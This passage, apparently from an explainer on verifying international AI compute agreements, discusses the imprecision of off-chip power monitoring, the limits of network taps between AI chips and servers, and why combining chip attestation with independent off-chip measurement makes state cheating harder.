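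The main weakness of off-chip monitoring is imprecision. If the sensors and the estimates of declared work are accurate only to within 5%, the Prover could hide work equal to 500 chips running continuously in a data centre with 10,000 chips. In a country with a million chips, the Prover could hide the work of 50,000, well above the scale that worries Baker and colleagues. They therefore think off-chip monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

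Network taps could give more detail, but the most useful places for them are the hardest to reach. Links between neighbouring AI chips carry terabytes each second through proprietary hardware, which its makers would have to redesign to allow taps. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, but that would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps would have to discard most of the traffic, and nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the remaining samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Encrypted traffic would also reveal little unless the Prover shared the keys, which would weaken the protection of its models.

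Attestation can identify exactly which firmware a chip started with, and off-chip devices can measure roughly how much work it did. Using both would force a cheating state to keep two kinds of evidence consistent, because faking attestations with a stolen identity key would not change the building's power use, and a state that disguised its power use would still have to explain what its chips reported. This benefit depends on keeping the two systems independent. If the same company made the chips and the sensors, or the same CA certified both, one stolen key could undermine both.
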